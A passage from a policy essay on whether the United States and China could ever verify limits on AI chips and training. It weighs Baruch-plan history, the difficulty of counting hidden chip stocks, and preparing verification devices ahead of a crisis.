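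The monopoly explains the Soviet refusal less fully. Stalin began a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, the month of Hiroshima, which suggests that American power spurred him on. But he also opposed foreign inspectors in general, and the two governments were already in conflict over Eastern Europe and Iran. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

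The Soviet Union had its own bomb from 1949 but did not admit foreign nuclear inspectors until the mid-1980s, which also counts against blaming the American monopoly alone. The United States kept a larger arsenal for many of those years, so inequality may have remained an obstacle, but it cannot easily explain the whole delay.

The ten countries that voted for the plan provide some evidence for the trading account. Wu suggests that many of them could not afford their own nuclear programme and hoped the plan would give them access to nuclear energy. The Soviet Union knew it could develop the technology itself. But most of the ten were also on good terms with Washington, so nuclear energy may not have been what persuaded them.

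There is no good evidence that the American and Soviet governments would both have accepted adequate inspection at any time between 1945 and 1949. *You need to know about the Baruch plan*, a blog post that compares the episode with AI, says the Soviet test of 1949 effectively closed the window for a central atomic authority. The test did make control harder, because a second country now had bombs to give up, but the window may never have been open.

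### Whether agreement is easier between equals

If inequality prevents agreement, governments might do better to wait until they are roughly equal. Wu writes that the Soviets were consistently reluctant to negotiate from a weaker military position, and mentions this as one explanation for the late start of the SALT talks. The INF Treaty also came when both sides had missiles in Europe to give up. Zaidi and Dafoe list nuclear and conventional parity among the circumstances, very different from the actual ones, in which international control might have succeeded, because equals can more easily find a symmetrical bargain.

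The same reasoning applies to chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that the United States has about 16 million H100-equivalents and China about two million. A common ceiling of two million would require the United States to give up seven-eighths of its stock, while equal percentage cuts would preserve its eightfold lead. If both countries had 16 million, either rule would treat them alike. They could also open data centres of similar size to inspection in pairs, so that neither revealed much more than the other at any stage.

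But waiting could make the means of verification much worse. Suppose China reached 16 million chips by making 14 million at home, and outsiders could estimate this output only to within 30 per cent. The uncertainty would be 4.2 million chips, more than twice China's stock at the end of 2025. Inspectors who arrived then could count the chips they were shown, but could not easily prove there were no others. Nuclear weapons presented the same difficulty. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, there were fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. A 1 per cent error in counting them would therefore have grown from less than one bomb to more than a hundred.

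The superpowers could tolerate errors of that size because each extra warhead mattered less. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, and they see no obvious plateau for AI. A hundred hidden warheads would have changed little between countries that each had thousands. With AI, a country might use a hidden cluster to train a model that put it well ahead, and between close rivals even a small secret gain could decide who led. The parity argument is therefore weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons.

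Governments could reduce the harm from waiting by starting to keep records now. For example, each could give the other a cryptographic commitment to its monthly chip production and reveal the figures only after a treaty. A factory could still leave chips out of its records from the start, but its government would have to plan the deception years before signing the treaty.

### Preparing for consent that may come suddenly

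Even if neither government would consent today, a crisis could change that quickly. Ten months after Hiroshima, the United States officially proposed handing its atomic industry to an international body. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical proposals can win serious support when a new technology is spectacularly disruptive and political leaders feel the old order has broken down.

That support may not last. By the middle of 1946, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of international control of atomic energy, partly because of the discovery of a Soviet spy ring and a dispute over Soviet troops in Iran. An AI crisis could also divide the two governments, particularly if each blamed the other.

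A short period of consent is useful only if the means are nearly ready:

*usable time = duration of consent − remaining preparation time*

Suppose both governments would consent to verification for 18 months after a crisis. If engineers needed four more years to finish the monitoring devices, the devices would come too late, but if earlier work had cut the remaining preparation to six months, they could be used for a year. Inspectors could begin counting chips sooner, but a count would not show whether anyone was breaking a limit on training. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports a similar argument about safety research from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. He thinks important ideas would leak even from a project as secretive as Los Alamos. Rivals would then be close behind, so a developer that had put off its safety work would have very little time to do it.

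Preparation could also make consent more likely. Harack and colleagues argue that research and policy changes now can reduce the costs and security concerns of a future agreement. A government that would never let foreigners read its models' weights might accept a tested device that kept the weights hidden. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise suggests that good verification methods could help bring about agreements. If so, governments do not consent today partly because they lack good verification methods.

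This is a convincing reason to develop the methods early, but it doesn't support the deadline in the closing-window argument, because governments would need to be ready for a crisis whether TSMC or Chinese factories made most of the chips. If American agencies alone design the devices, Beijing may distrust them as it did the H20, so research that both countries can examine is more likely to be useful.

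### What would show that a window existed

Another reply is that an opportunity can exist without anyone taking it. Washington has not publicly offered Beijing reciprocal inspections, with or without chips in exchange, so the lack of a treaty does not prove that China would have refused one. The 1945 case is similarly uncertain. Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, suggested bringing the Soviet Union into atomic development soon after the war, before suspicion grew, but the government did not follow his advice. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have been enough, though one historian they cite speculates that if Stalin had died that autumn, his successors might have been more accommodating.

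The reply is logically sound, but it shows only that a window might have existed. Anyone who claims that one did exist should be able to describe an offer that both governments would have accepted. It is also difficult to show that there was no window, because that requires showing that every realistic offer would have failed.

Government records could help show whether verification was ever possible. Stalin's cables became available only decades later, and they support the view that he wanted to avoid looking obstructive while he built a bomb. Records from Washington and Beijing since 2022 might show whether either government considered mutual inspection and, if so, why it decided against it. Evidence that both would have accepted inspection in 2023, and that uncounted chips have since made it unworkable, would support the claim that verification was once possible but no longer is.

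The best way to test whether verification is possible now would be for each government to invite the other's inspectors to count the chips in one civilian data centre, with the two centres similar in size. If both accepted, they could build on that consent by trying more intrusive checks. If either refused even with good protection for its secrets, the claim that verification was never possible would look stronger. If they accepted only after a serious AI incident, that would suggest that the period in which verification is possible was still to come.

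Repeated offers could also help distinguish between the accounts of leverage. If Beijing accepted inspections only when Washington added better chips to the offer, that would support the trading account. If Beijing became more cooperative after Washington relaxed its controls, suspicion would be the better explanation. If American interest in mutual inspection grew as Chinese chips improved, that would suggest that the earlier American lead had made agreement seem unnecessary.

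On the public evidence, there has probably been no period since 2022 in which mutual verification was possible. The United States has shown no willingness to admit Chinese inspectors to its AI data centres, and a mutual treaty would have been impossible without that, whatever Beijing might have accepted. In 2026 the two governments agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, which shows that they can cooperate a little, but the agreement doesn't give either of them any access to the other's data centres.
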